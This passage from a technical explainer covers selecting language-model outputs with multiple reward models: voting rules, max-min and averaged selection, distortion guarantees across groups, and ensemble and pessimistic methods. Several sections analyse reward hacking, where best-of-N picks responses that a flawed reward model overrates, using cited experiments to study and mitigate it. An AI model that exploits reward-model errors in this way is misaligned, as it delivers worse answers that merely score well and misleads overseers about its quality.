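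A vote can do worse than averaging for both the average user and the worst-off group. Suppose each group's ballot is weighted by its share, 70%, 20% and 10%. Group 1 then has a majority, so Copeland's method and instant-runoff voting select A. Choosing A over B raises group 1's reward by 0.05 but lowers group 2's by 0.70 and group 3's by 0.10. The expected reward is 0.66, compared with 0.77 for B, which averaging would select. Under the Borda count, A and B tie.

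An advantage of ignoring the size of differences is that a group cannot gain influence by exaggerating its scores. When the fourth group, which dislikes nearly all medical advice from a machine, joins with an equal vote, the Borda count and Copeland's method still return B, whereas max-min selection had switched to A. But the result of a vote depends on which groups are on the list. If a developer splits group 3 into two identical groups, B, C and D tie under the Borda count with 7 points each.

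### Near-copies in the pool

A language model often gives the same answer several times in slightly different words, and these near-copies can change the result of a vote. Suppose the pool gains three responses almost identical to D, and every group ranks them just below D. On group 3's ballot, the copies come between D and B, so D gains three points and B gains none. B and D each gain three points on the other two ballots. D now wins by 13 points to 12.

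Near-copies of a response can also make it lose. If six of ten reward models rank one answer first and four rank another first, the first answer wins when the most first-place votes decides. If the pool contains two versions of that answer, its votes may split three and three, and the other answer wins with four. Instant-runoff voting avoids this by eliminating one version and transferring its votes to the other. This resistance to near-copies is called independence of clones. It is guaranteed only if every reward model ranks the copies next to each other, which may not happen because rewording a response can change its score.

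Copeland's method still returns B after the copies of D are added, since B beats each of them. But when no candidate beats all the others, copies can change how many contests each candidate wins. Averaged and max-min selection on raw scores do not have this problem, because a candidate's score does not depend on the other candidates.

### A single reward model already holds a vote

Training one reward model on everyone's comparisons also amounts to a Borda count. In their survey of social choice and alignment, Halpern and colleagues prove this for unlimited data and a model that can give each response any score. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of people who prefer y to z. Setting the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss to zero gives, for every response y,

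average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y ≻ z),

where z is a random response from the comparison data. The right-hand side is y's Borda score. The left-hand side increases with r(y), so responses with higher Borda scores get higher rewards. Many developers first replace the raters' judgements of each pair with the majority's choice. The fitted model then ranks responses as Copeland's method does.

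Real reward models cannot score each response independently, because the same parameters determine all the scores. The survey describes a proof that a reward model linear in fixed features can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the other. If separate reward models vote and all of them rank response y above response z, a Borda count or a Copeland vote will also rank y above z. In a Borda count, y gets more points than z from every ballot. In a Copeland vote, y wins every majority contest that z wins and also beats z.

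### Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a complete four-step selection method in which the voters are reward models of individual people.

1. Learn a small number K of shared reward functions, called bases, from many people's comparisons. Each person's reward model is a weighted sum of the bases, and Bradley-Terry training fits the bases and the weights together.
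2. Choose a jury from these personal reward models.
3. Generate a varied set of candidate responses, have each juror rank them, and return the winner of the vote.
4. As people's values change, collect comparisons from new people and fit only their K weights, keeping the bases fixed.

A new personal model needs little data and storage because its only unknowns are the user's K weights. Earlier work that Freedman cites found that ten comparisons can be enough to estimate them. Storing a separate large reward model for each of thousands of people would be impractical.

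Freedman chooses instant-runoff voting because language models tend to produce clusters of similar responses, which could otherwise split the votes of like-minded jurors. An operator can switch to another voting rule without retraining and can inspect each juror's ballot afterwards.

The choice of jury also matters. If 10% of people belong to a group, a random jury of 30 includes three of them on average and has a 4% chance of including none. Three jurors can change a close vote but cannot block a response that the other 27 want.

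To keep the jury current, Freedman proposes recruiting new jurors each period and keeping those from the last ω periods. Suppose the distribution of people's values shifts by at most δ per period, where δ measures the average distance people's values would have to move to turn one distribution into the next. The population of j periods ago is then at most jδ away from today's. Averaging over the window gives a distance of at most (ω − 1)δ/2. A longer window therefore makes the jury larger but more out of date. The full bound also includes errors from sampling people and estimating their weights.

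### Its experiments

The experiments used simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The six bases were moral concerns from a psychological questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman set each century's typical weights by hand, with two factions per century, such as traditionalists and reformists in the 16th. Each simulated person made 20 noisy comparisons. The personal models fitted to these comparisons ranked 86% to 91% of response pairs the same way as the person's true reward function.

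Juries of 30 then voted on ten responses to each of three questions, about women's rights, marriage and witchcraft. Claude Opus 5 wrote the responses, including some deliberate near-copies. Freedman repeated each vote with 200 different juries. When all the jurors came from one century, the same response won most often under all four voting rules in seven of the nine combinations of century and question. With ten jurors from each century, this happened for only one of the three questions. The table shows which response won most often with these mixed juries, and how often it won.

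| Question | Most first places | Instant-runoff | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rights for women? | No, on religious grounds (55%) | No, on religious grounds (67%) | Votes for women who did war work (66%) | Votes for women who did war work (66%) |
| Should the husband head the household? | Yes, he governs it (47%) | Yes, he governs it (41%) | Yes, but he should listen (70%) | Yes, but he should listen (80%) |
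| Should the state punish witchcraft? | Yes (63%) | Yes (88%) | Yes (93%) | Yes (81%) |

On the questions about women's rights and marriage, the Borda count and Copeland's method returned more moderate responses. The 16th-century jurors agreed with one another much more than the mixed jury did, so most of them probably ranked the same response first. Instant-runoff voting can eliminate a compromise early if few jurors rank it first, as happened to C in the fever example. Independence of clones therefore does not make a rule good at finding compromises.

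On witchcraft, the jury's makeup mattered more than the voting rule. The most frequent outcome was the same under all four rules, although a third of the jurors came from the 21st century. Juries drawn only from that century voted against punishment under every rule.

These results show how the rules behave on invented preferences. Freedman points out that the weights chosen for a jury of similar people largely determine the winner. The responses came from prompts designed to cover particular moral positions, so the experiment does not show how often near-copies would change the vote in an ordinary pool of samples.

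### Earlier experiments with consensus statements

Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind had already used predicted individual preferences to choose among sampled texts. Their 2022 experiments, with 3,211 people in 746 small groups, compared selection by the average, the product and the minimum of these predictions. The reward model predicted agreement from one person's opinion at a time, so the same network could act as a separate reward model for each participant.

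In over 70% of comparisons, participants preferred statements selected by the average to those that the same kind of language model produced with prompting alone. In 65% of cases, the statement a participant rated highest also beat the opinion they rated highest among those written by other people. Those people were not trying to write consensus statements, so this result does not compare the model with human mediators.

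The statements reflected the particular people in the group. In some cases, the researchers secretly left one or two participants' opinions out of the model's input. Those participants agreed with the statement less, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same as everyone else did.

Averaging predicted agreement requires one person's score to be comparable with another's, which Bakker and colleagues assumed for simplicity. Two years later, a team with many of the same members replaced the average with a vote. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, called their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It worked as follows:

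1. Each participant, usually in a group of five, wrote a short opinion in private.
2. A language model generated 16 candidate statements from the opinions. A reward model predicted each person's ranking of them, and the Schulze method, which is independent of clones, picked a winner. Like Copeland's method, it uses majority contests between pairs.
3. The participants ranked several such winners themselves, and the same voting method chose one.
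4. They wrote criticisms of it, and the system produced and selected revised statements in the same way.

The experiments had 5,734 participants, all in the United Kingdom. In one, 75 groups compared the system's statements with those of a group member who was trained as a mediator and could earn a bonus for a winning statement. Participants preferred the system's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, about 126 words versus 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. This experiment tested the whole system, so it does not show how much the voting rule contributed.

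The criticisms seem to have helped minorities more than the vote did. The researchers estimated how much weight a statement gave to minority opinions by measuring where each text lay between the two sides of a question. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first winning statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. After the round of criticism, the weight rose to 0.36. Participants preferred the revised statement in 64% to 68% of comparisons.

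People's views also moved closer together. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone was on the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions showed no such change. The main results held in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population.

Both studies used versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model far weaker than current ones. Later work includes *Deliberative Machines*, a University of Waterloo thesis that uses conversations with a language model to help people work out their values, and trains individual reward models on the results. Another later work, an article by Palomo Hernández, examines the norms and values that the designers built into the Habermas Machine. The later essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that few studies have measured how well such tools work.

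### How much welfare a vote can lose

Because ballots and comparisons omit the strength of preferences, a rule that uses them may miss the response with the highest average reward. Distortion measures the possible loss. For rewards between 0 and 1, it is the largest possible value of

(highest average reward that any choice could achieve) / (average reward of the rule's choice),

over all reward functions consistent with what the rule has observed. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means that the rule may get only half the achievable average.

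Suppose 51% of people value response y at 0.01 and response z at 0, while the other 49% value y at 0 and z at 1. A majority vote chooses y, which has an average reward of 0.0051, even though z's average is 0.49, or 96 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as the majority's preference for y gets weaker.

Inconsistent choices can reveal something about how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose people follow the Bradley-Terry model, choosing y over z with probability σ(β(r(y) − r(z))), where a higher β means more consistent choices. With β = 1, the majority, who favor y by 0.01, pick it only slightly more than half the time, while the minority, who favor z by 1, pick it 73% of the time. Overall, z wins 61% of comparisons. A vote among reward models loses this information because it counts a lead of 0.01 the same as a lead of 1.

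Halpern and colleagues report bounds for large β when each person makes one comparison. Choosing the response with the highest reward under a single pooled reward model has a worst-case distortion of at least about β and at most a constant times β². No rule can guarantee a distortion below about β/2.

A maximal lottery achieves this limit. It assigns probabilities to the candidates so that no other lottery beats it on average in pairwise comparisons. If one candidate beats all the others, the maximal lottery always returns it. If majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, it randomises among them. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes maximal lotteries as a way to align language models. In the fever example, the maximal lottery always returns B, whereas the lottery with the highest worst-group expected reward returns B or D with equal probability. Good worst-case distortion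 for the population therefore does not protect the worst-off group.

### A guarantee for every group

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, from October 2026, extends the result to groups by giving different users different lotteries. The system needs each user's group memberships, for example from account settings, and the groups may overlap. The theory covers one prompt with a fixed list of responses and assumes that each user in the training data makes a single comparison.

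The method keeps a lottery and a weight for each group. When a user arrives during training, it mixes the lotteries of the groups the user belongs to, collects a comparison from the user, and updates those groups. K groups can produce up to 2ᴷ combinations of memberships, many with little data, so the method does not solve a separate problem for each combination, although that would be simpler.

With enough data, no fixed lottery beats the resulting system on average within any group. This leads to a guarantee about rewards. Let f(d) = 2σ(βd) − 1 be the probability of winning minus the probability of losing for a response whose reward is higher by d. Between 0 and 1, the curve f lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope β/2, and above the straight line with slope f(1). For any rewards u and v between 0 and 1, it follows that

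f(u − v) ≤ (β/2)u − f(1)v.

Let u be a user's reward from the system and v the same user's reward from the group's best fixed lottery. Since the system does not lose to that lottery on average, the average of f(u − v) over the group is at least zero. If W is the group's average reward from the system and W* its average from the best fixed lottery, then

W*/W ≤ (β/2)/f(1) = (β/2)(e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1).

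The bound is 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.07 for β = 4, so every group gets at least 92% of its own best average in the first case and 48% in the second. The bound goes to infinity as choices become perfectly consistent. The paper also proves a stronger result for groups whose members want similar things. If they all share a favourite response and the system may return it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

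Limited data adds a further error. In the larger of the two experiments, about 3,000 people each made one comparison among four options. For a group containing half of them, the error bound at 95% confidence is above 1, the largest possible value of f, so the theorem guarantees nothing for such a group at this sample size and the measurements matter more.

That experiment used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The researchers turned the ratings into simulated comparisons, trained on those, and tested the results on other people's ratings. They compared six groups, including one of everybody and others defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. The second experiment used six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", which Claude Haiku 4.5 rated while playing 16 different personas. The table gives the distortion for the worst-served group, relative to that group's own best lottery.

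| Method | Coffee | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Different lotteries for different groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| One learned lottery for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, learning one lottery for everyone served the worst-off group worse than choosing at random did. It raised the average reward across the population but lowered the average for several groups. These figures come from perfectly consistent choices, for which the theory gives no guarantee. With noisy choices at β = 4, the group-based method still had a distortion of 1.09 for coffee and 1.06 for the answers.

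### Comparison with the max-min guarantee

The groupwise guarantee needs only comparisons, while max-min selection needs a reward for each group on a common scale. Halpern and colleagues explain that this difference matters because one comparison per person is not enough to determine which response a more egalitarian rule should select.

In return, the groupwise guarantee is weaker. It covers a group's average reward over its members and over the random draw, so an individual user can still get a very poor response. It is also relative to the group's own best lottery, so a group that likes none of the responses may get almost no reward and still have a distortion of 1. Max-min selection, by contrast, guarantees the response with the highest worst-group reward in the pool.

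The groupwise method also requires knowing each person's group, which max-min selection does not. In the fever example, a system given each parent's group could learn to give A to group 1, B to group 2 and D to group 3. Without that information, it would have to use the same lottery for everyone, and the maximal lottery returns B. Group 3's reward for its favourite is three times its reward for B. Max-min selection returns C, for which the largest such ratio in any group is 1.8.

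## What errors in the reward models do to each rule

The guarantees for each rule assume that every score equals the reward it stands for. In practice, reward models make mistakes, and a response that a model overrates is more likely to be selected.

### Fairness and caution

A developer may train several reward models because groups want different things, or because one reward is hard to estimate and several estimates are safer than one. Judging each response by its lowest score can serve either purpose. It is fair to the groups because a response must serve all of them to score well, and it is cautious about estimation errors because a response must look good in every estimate.

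Using one model per group makes max-min selection fairer to the groups but gives little protection against model errors. Suppose that in the fever example, group 3's model scores B at 0.60 when the true reward is 0.30. B's lowest score is then 0.60, so max-min selection returns B instead of C. The other two models cannot correct the mistake, because they estimate what other groups want. If the developer had trained five models for group 3 and only one made this mistake, the lowest of the five scores would be 0.30 and their average 0.36. With either figure as group 3's score for B, max-min selection would still return C.

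A developer who faces both problems can therefore train several models per group, combine the scores within each group, and then take the minimum across groups. DARC has separate parameters for these two steps.

### How far errors carry

If every score is within e of the true reward, each response's lowest score is within e of its true worst-group reward. If the highest true worst-group reward among the candidates is s*, the candidate with that reward has a lowest score of at least s* − e. Max-min selection returns the candidate with the highest lowest score, so that score is also at least s* − e, and the candidate's true worst-group reward is at least s* − 2e.

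In the fever example, errors below 0.05 cannot change the max-min choice. Errors just above 0.05 can lower C's scores and raise D's enough that the rule picks D, which lowers the worst-group reward by 0.10, just under 2e.

The same argument works for any rule whose objective changes by at most e when every score changes by at most e.

| Rule | Objective | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Single-reward selection | Chosen group's reward | 2e |
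| Averaged selection | Weighted mean | 2e |
| Max-min selection | Worst-group reward | 2e |
| Soft worst case | S_g | 2e |
| Best lottery | Lowest expected reward | 2e |
| Minimax regret | Largest regret | 4e |

The loss can be twice as large for minimax regret because each regret is the difference between two scores, and both may be wrong.

Voting has no such bound. Suppose groups 1 and 2 value one response at 0.501 and another at 0.500, while group 3 values them at 1 and 0. All three groups prefer the first response. Errors of 0.001 in the reward models can reverse the ballots of groups 1 and 2. The second response then wins by two votes to one, and group 3 gets a response it values at 0 instead of 1.

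A limit on every error is a strong assumption, since a reward model may be accurate on most responses and badly wrong on a few. The mean squared error is easier to estimate. Let δₘ be the error of group m's model on a response, and εₘ² the average of δₘ² over base-model responses. The error in a response's lowest score is at most the largest |δₘ|, whose square is at most Σₘ δₘ². The lowest score's mean squared error is therefore at most Σₘ εₘ². For the equal-weight average over M groups, the bound is (1/M) Σₘ εₘ², because the square of the mean error is at most the mean of the squared errors.

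With three groups and a mean squared error of 0.01 each, a typical score is off by about 0.10. The typical error is then at most 0.17 for the minimum and 0.10 for the average. If the three models' errors are independent and average zero, the typical error of the average falls to 0.06. The minimum can reach its bound of 0.17 when every response serves all groups equally, every error is downward, and no two models err on the same response.

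### Noise counts against balanced responses

Random noise also biases the minimum downwards. If each score contains independent noise with mean zero, a response's average score is still correct on average, but its lowest score is too low on average because the minimum tends to select a score that the noise has reduced.

The downward bias in the lowest score is largest for responses that serve all groups equally, since noise can make any group's score the lowest. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the expected lowest score of such a response is below its true value by 0.56σ for two groups, 0.85σ for three, 1.16σ for five and 1.54σ for ten. If one group's reward is far below the others, that group's score is nearly always the lowest, and there is almost no bias.

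Max-min selection is meant to find balanced responses, so this bias works against that purpose. The table shows the effect on B and C when σ is 0.20.

| Candidate | Rewards | Worst-group reward | Expected lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.80, 0.90, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.55, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

C's lead over B falls from 0.20 to 0.08, and B's lowest score is higher than C's 37% of the time. If each response had one noisy score, with true values of 0.30 for B and 0.50 for C, the order would be wrong only 24% of the time.

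Averaging within each group reduces the bias. With four models per group and independent errors, the noise falls to 0.10 and C's expected lead recovers to about 0.16.

### Why a larger pool can give worse responses

Reward hacking, in which the rule picks a response that the reward model overrates, becomes more likely as the pool grows. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured this in *From Curiosity to Caution*, using a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta and a single reward model. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard, which contains varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

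Huang and colleagues explain the rise and fall with two quantities. One is ε², the score's mean squared error over base-model responses. The other is coverage, which measures how easily the base model produces responses like those of a better model π*:

κ = E[π*(y | x) / π(y | x)], with y drawn from π*.

If π* is the base model restricted to good responses, and these have total probability p under the base model, the ratio is always 1/p, so κ = 1/p. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a large enough pool, the expected reward of best-of-N falls short of that of π* by at most a constant times

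κ log(1/ε)/N + √(N ε²).

The search term, κ log(1/ε)/N, falls as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good response. The error term, √(N ε²), grows with N. If we leave out the constant and the logarithm and set κ = 10 and ε = 0.01, their sum is 0.27 at N = 50, 0.19 at N = 160, 0.33 at N = 1,000 and 1.00 at N = 10,000.

The error term follows from the ratio π_N/π = N·uᴺ⁻¹ in the KL calculation. This ratio is never more than N, so best-of-N returns any response at most N times as often as the base model does. The mean squared error over the returned responses is therefore at most N ε², and the mean absolute error is at most ε√N. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows this way, up to logarithmic factors, so a better proof could not remove this growth.

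No method can guarantee a loss below ¼√(κ ε²), which is proportional to ε. Even with the best possible N, the loss from best-of-N can be proportional to ε^(2/3), which is larger when ε is small, because N must be large enough to find good responses but small enough to limit the effect of reward model errors.

### Pessimistic selection

The alternative from Huang and colleagues, which they call inference-time pessimism, uses a separate parameter β for protection. It aims to return each response with probability

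π(y | x) · max(0, (s(x, y) − λ)/β),

where s is the score and λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program estimates λ from the pool and then accepts or rejects candidates at random according to their weights.

Suppose the base model is equally likely to give each of the four fever responses, and s is the lowest of the three scores. With β = 0.1, the method returns C 58% of the time, D 33%, B 8% and A never. With β at 0.025 or below, it always returns C. A larger β spreads the probability more widely, so a mistake in one score has less effect.

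For a large enough pool, the loss is at most a constant times √(κ ε²) + βκ + ε²/β. This bound does not depend on N, so it does not weaken as the pool grows. With the best β, it is within a constant factor of the lowest loss any method can guarantee. However, choosing this β requires knowing κ and ε, and the method is not certain to return the candidate with the highest score.

The experiments used pools of up to 8,192 responses. With Phi-3-Mini, a small model from Microsoft, and a weak 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the gains were 13.1% for best-of-N and 12.4% for the pessimistic method. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because that method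 used its best β while best-of-N used one very large N.

Two related methods vary the amount of caution. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies a rule that chooses at random from the pool, with probabilities proportional to exp(βs), so a larger β means less caution. The paper finds that this rule reduces reward hacking, especially when the reward model is poor. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the rule for each prompt. When high scores are rare, it stays close to ordinary best-of-N, because caution would miss the few outstanding responses. When many responses score near the maximum, it applies more caution.

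Yu and colleagues instead lower the scores of unusual responses. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network's error is larger on responses unlike those it was trained on, so they subtract a multiple of that error from the reward model's score. With 512 samples, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% on GSM8K and from 1.7% to 11.0% on BigBench-Hard. Choosing the most typical response and ignoring the reward model reached 22.1% on BigBench-Hard, so using the reward model lowered accuracy there.

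### Best-of-N judged by win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable verdict on best-of-N by measuring success with the win rate, the probability that the returned response is truly better than a fresh response from the base model. They argue that the win rate suits reward models better because developers train these models on comparisons and nobody observes a true numerical reward.

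They also use a different measure of error, the pairwise error ε_pw, which is the probability that the score and the true reward rank two random base-model responses differently, with ties counted as half. By the same argument as before, best-of-N increases the chance of such a mistake by a factor of at most N. They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N loses as little win rate as possible, apart from a logarithmic factor.

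The result is consistent with that of Huang and colleagues. A few responses with a very high true reward can greatly affect expected reward, but they hardly affect the win rate, because a win by a large margin counts the same as a narrow one. The theorem is also better for describing how the loss grows than for predicting its size. If a score puts one pair in ten in the wrong order, N times ε_pw reaches 1 at N = 10, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

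Reward hacking still occurs when N is large, but a small change keeps the guarantee from getting worse as N grows. The system returns a random response from the top N/k, for a fixed k, instead of the highest-scoring one. With 64 samples and k = 16, it picks one of the top four. For any N, it returns a given response at most about k times as often as the base model does, so the error term is k·ε_pw instead of N·ε_pw. As N grows, the win rate measured by the score itself approaches 1 − 1/(2k), or 97% for k = 16.

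### Which results apply to several groups

The theorem from Huang and colleagues holds for any single score, including a minimum or an average. For max-min selection, "reward" means worst-group reward, and ε² is the mean squared error of the minimum, which is at most the sum of the groups' errors. For averaged selection, ε² is at most the mean of the groups' errors. If the M groups' models are equally accurate, the error term in the bound is therefore √M times as large for the minimum as for the average.

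More groups also make good responses rarer, which raises κ. If a good response must be in the top half for every group, κ is 2 for one group and 32 for five independent groups. Max-min selection over many groups therefore needs a large pool to find a good response, but errors in the reward models make a large pool risky.

The win-rate results also hold for any single score, including the minimum or the average, but the developer has to measure the pairwise error after combining the scores. Low pairwise errors in the individual models do not guarantee a low error in the combined score. In the fever example, adding 0.25 to all of group 3's scores leaves each group's model with no pairwise errors, but the minimum then orders two of the six pairs wrongly.

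### What ensembles of reward models can fix

Researchers have mostly tested the minimum as a form of caution, with several models that estimate the same reward. Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. Its judgments, a quarter of them deliberately reversed in one version of the experiment, served as training data for the five smaller reward models. The large model then judged the responses that the small ones selected. Besides the mean and the minimum, they tested a variance penalty:

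(mean of the five scores) − λ × (variance of the five scores).

The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all beat selection by a single model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean eventually selected worse responses as the pool grew, while the minimum and the variance penalty showed no such decline with up to 12,500 samples.

Later in 2023, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using real human preferences. They trained language models from scratch with five random seeds, then made five reward models from each. They compared ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared one run and differed only in the final training on preferences. They also added a term to the training loss to keep each pair's scores centred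 near zero, because arbitrary constants in the models' scores would otherwise make a minimum across models meaningless.

Reward models from different pretraining runs gave different responses the top score out of 16 more than half the time. Summaries of Reddit posts chosen by the mean score of five such models beat the starting model's summaries in 90% of cases, compared with 87.3% for five reward models from one pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model. These comparisons used the scores of a larger reward model trained on the same preference data.

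The mean usually did as well or nearly as well as any other way of combining the scores, and the minimum was generally worse. The minimum and a penalty on disagreement did slightly better only for the smaller reward models on the summary task. Cautious rules may therefore be more useful when the individual models are noisy, which would also fit the results from Coste and colleagues with reversed labels.

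No ensemble corrected mistakes that all its members made. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models against the ensembles, the share of helpful answers written as lists rose to about half, compared with about 8% of answers in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long. In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left fewer details that could be wrong. These changes occurred during training, which moves a model further from its starting point than selection among a few dozen samples does.

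### Shared error

A simple formula shows how much averaging can help. Suppose J reward models, or judges, estimate the same quality. Each has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard identity for the error of their mean score:

variance = σ² [1/J + ((J − 1)/J) ρ].

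The error of the mean is the sum of the judges' errors divided by J, so its variance is 1/J² times the sum of J variances, each σ², and J(J − 1) covariances, which average ρσ². Five judges reduce the variance to 0.20σ² when ρ is 0, but only to 0.60σ² when ρ is 0.5. At ρ = 0.5, five judges are therefore equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and adding more judges can't reduce the variance below 0.50σ². In one of Afrin and Shihab's experiments, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

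*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a model optimised for the mean of n reward models, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. If the reward models' errors average out to zero, the model's true reward approaches what it would be with the correct reward function, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the reward models share a bias, adding more of them brings the model closer to one optimised for the biased reward. The theorem does not cover best-of-N, but in the paper's experiments best-of-N came close to the highest reward possible for a given KL divergence.

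Disagreement between judges does not reveal an error they all share. Suppose a response's true quality is 0.30 and five judges all score it at 0.60. They would give the same scores if its true quality were 0.60. A variance penalty misses the error because the judges agree. Afrin and Shihab prove that shared error cannot be identified from the judges' scores alone without further assumptions.

They also bound the damage from selection. Let v be the variance of the mean score's error, and suppose the error's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The expected loss of quality, compared with the best candidate in the pool, is then at most

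2√(2v log N).

Going from 32 to 1,024 candidates raises this bound by only 41%. The bound from Huang and colleagues grows much faster, as √N, because it covers scores that are almost always right but hugely wrong on a few rare responses, and those rare errors are the main danger with large pools.

The theorem covers only fixed-weight averages, but the 2e bound gives a similar result for max-min selection. A pool of N candidates has MN scores. If each score's error has standard deviation σ and equally light tails, the largest error is on average at most σ√(2 log(2MN)). The expected loss of worst-group reward is therefore at most 2σ√(2 log(2MN)). With three groups and 32 candidates, this bound is 6.5σ. For the equal-weight average with independent errors, the bound on the loss of average reward is 3.0σ. Both are upper limits, so actual losses may be smaller and closer together.

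### A comparison of six rules

Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of combining five judges' scores. SmolLM2-360M, a very small language model, generated 32 answers to each of 120 test problems from GSM8K, whose final answers a program can check. The table shows how often each rule selected a correct answer.

| Rule | Correct answers selected |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 7.5% |
| CARE, which tries to remove shared errors | 9.2% |
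| Plain mean | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |
| Mean weighted by the judges' error covariances | 10.8% |

No rule was reliably better or worse than the plain mean. The minimum solved 13 problems and the mean solved 12, a difference that could easily be chance. A perfect rule would have solved about 37% of the problems, so every rule missed most of the correct answers in the pool.

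Using the mean score of all five judges raised the share of correct answers by 2.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8) compared with the average result for a single judge. It also reduced how much the judges overrated the selected answers, and every other rule except the covariance-weighted mean did worse than the plain mean on that measure.

The test covers one task and a generator that solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, so rules that performed alike might differ with a stronger model. All five judges estimated the same thing, whether an answer was correct, so the test is evidence about using the minimum score to guard against judge errors. It does not show whether max-min selection helps the worst-off group when groups want different things.

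### What a developer can check

Finding errors that the reward models share requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on those models. For mathematics or code, a program can often check the answer. For preferences, members of each group need to rate the selected responses, because an average over everyone could hide a group that the system serves badly. It takes about 400 independent ratings from a group to estimate the share of its members who prefer the selected response to a base-model response, to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence.

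A held-out judge, meaning a reward model that the selection rule never uses, is cheaper but may share the errors of the models the rule does use. Eisenstein and colleagues used two evaluators, one trained on the same preference data as the ensemble and one not trained on it, and found more reward hacking with the second. Held-out judges can also disagree with each other. Afrin and Shihab compared two from different model families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where groups' preferences are most likely to matter.

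When a developer subtracts a single held-out judge's score from every other judge's, the held-out judge's random errors appear in all the differences and look like a shared mistake. Afrin and Shihab show that two held-out judges solve this problem if their errors are unrelated to each other and to those of the judges under test. The developer computes one set of differences with each held-out judge and takes the covariance between the two sets, so the random errors cancel on average. They also derive a guarantee from such measurements, but with 80 pairs of responses it was too weak to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would need around 100,000 pairs.

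The developer can also use the outside measure to set a limit on N. The developer draws one large pool for each test prompt, applies the rule to the first 4, 16, 64 and 256 responses, and has each group rate the selected ones. The highest score in the pool never falls as N grows, so only these ratings can show when a larger pool starts to do harm. For max-min selection, the limit should be the N at which the worst-off group's average rating peaks. For averaged selection, it should be the N at which the weighted average of the groups' ratings peaks. The best limit can differ between kinds of prompt, so one that works for cooking questions needs a separate test on medical ones.
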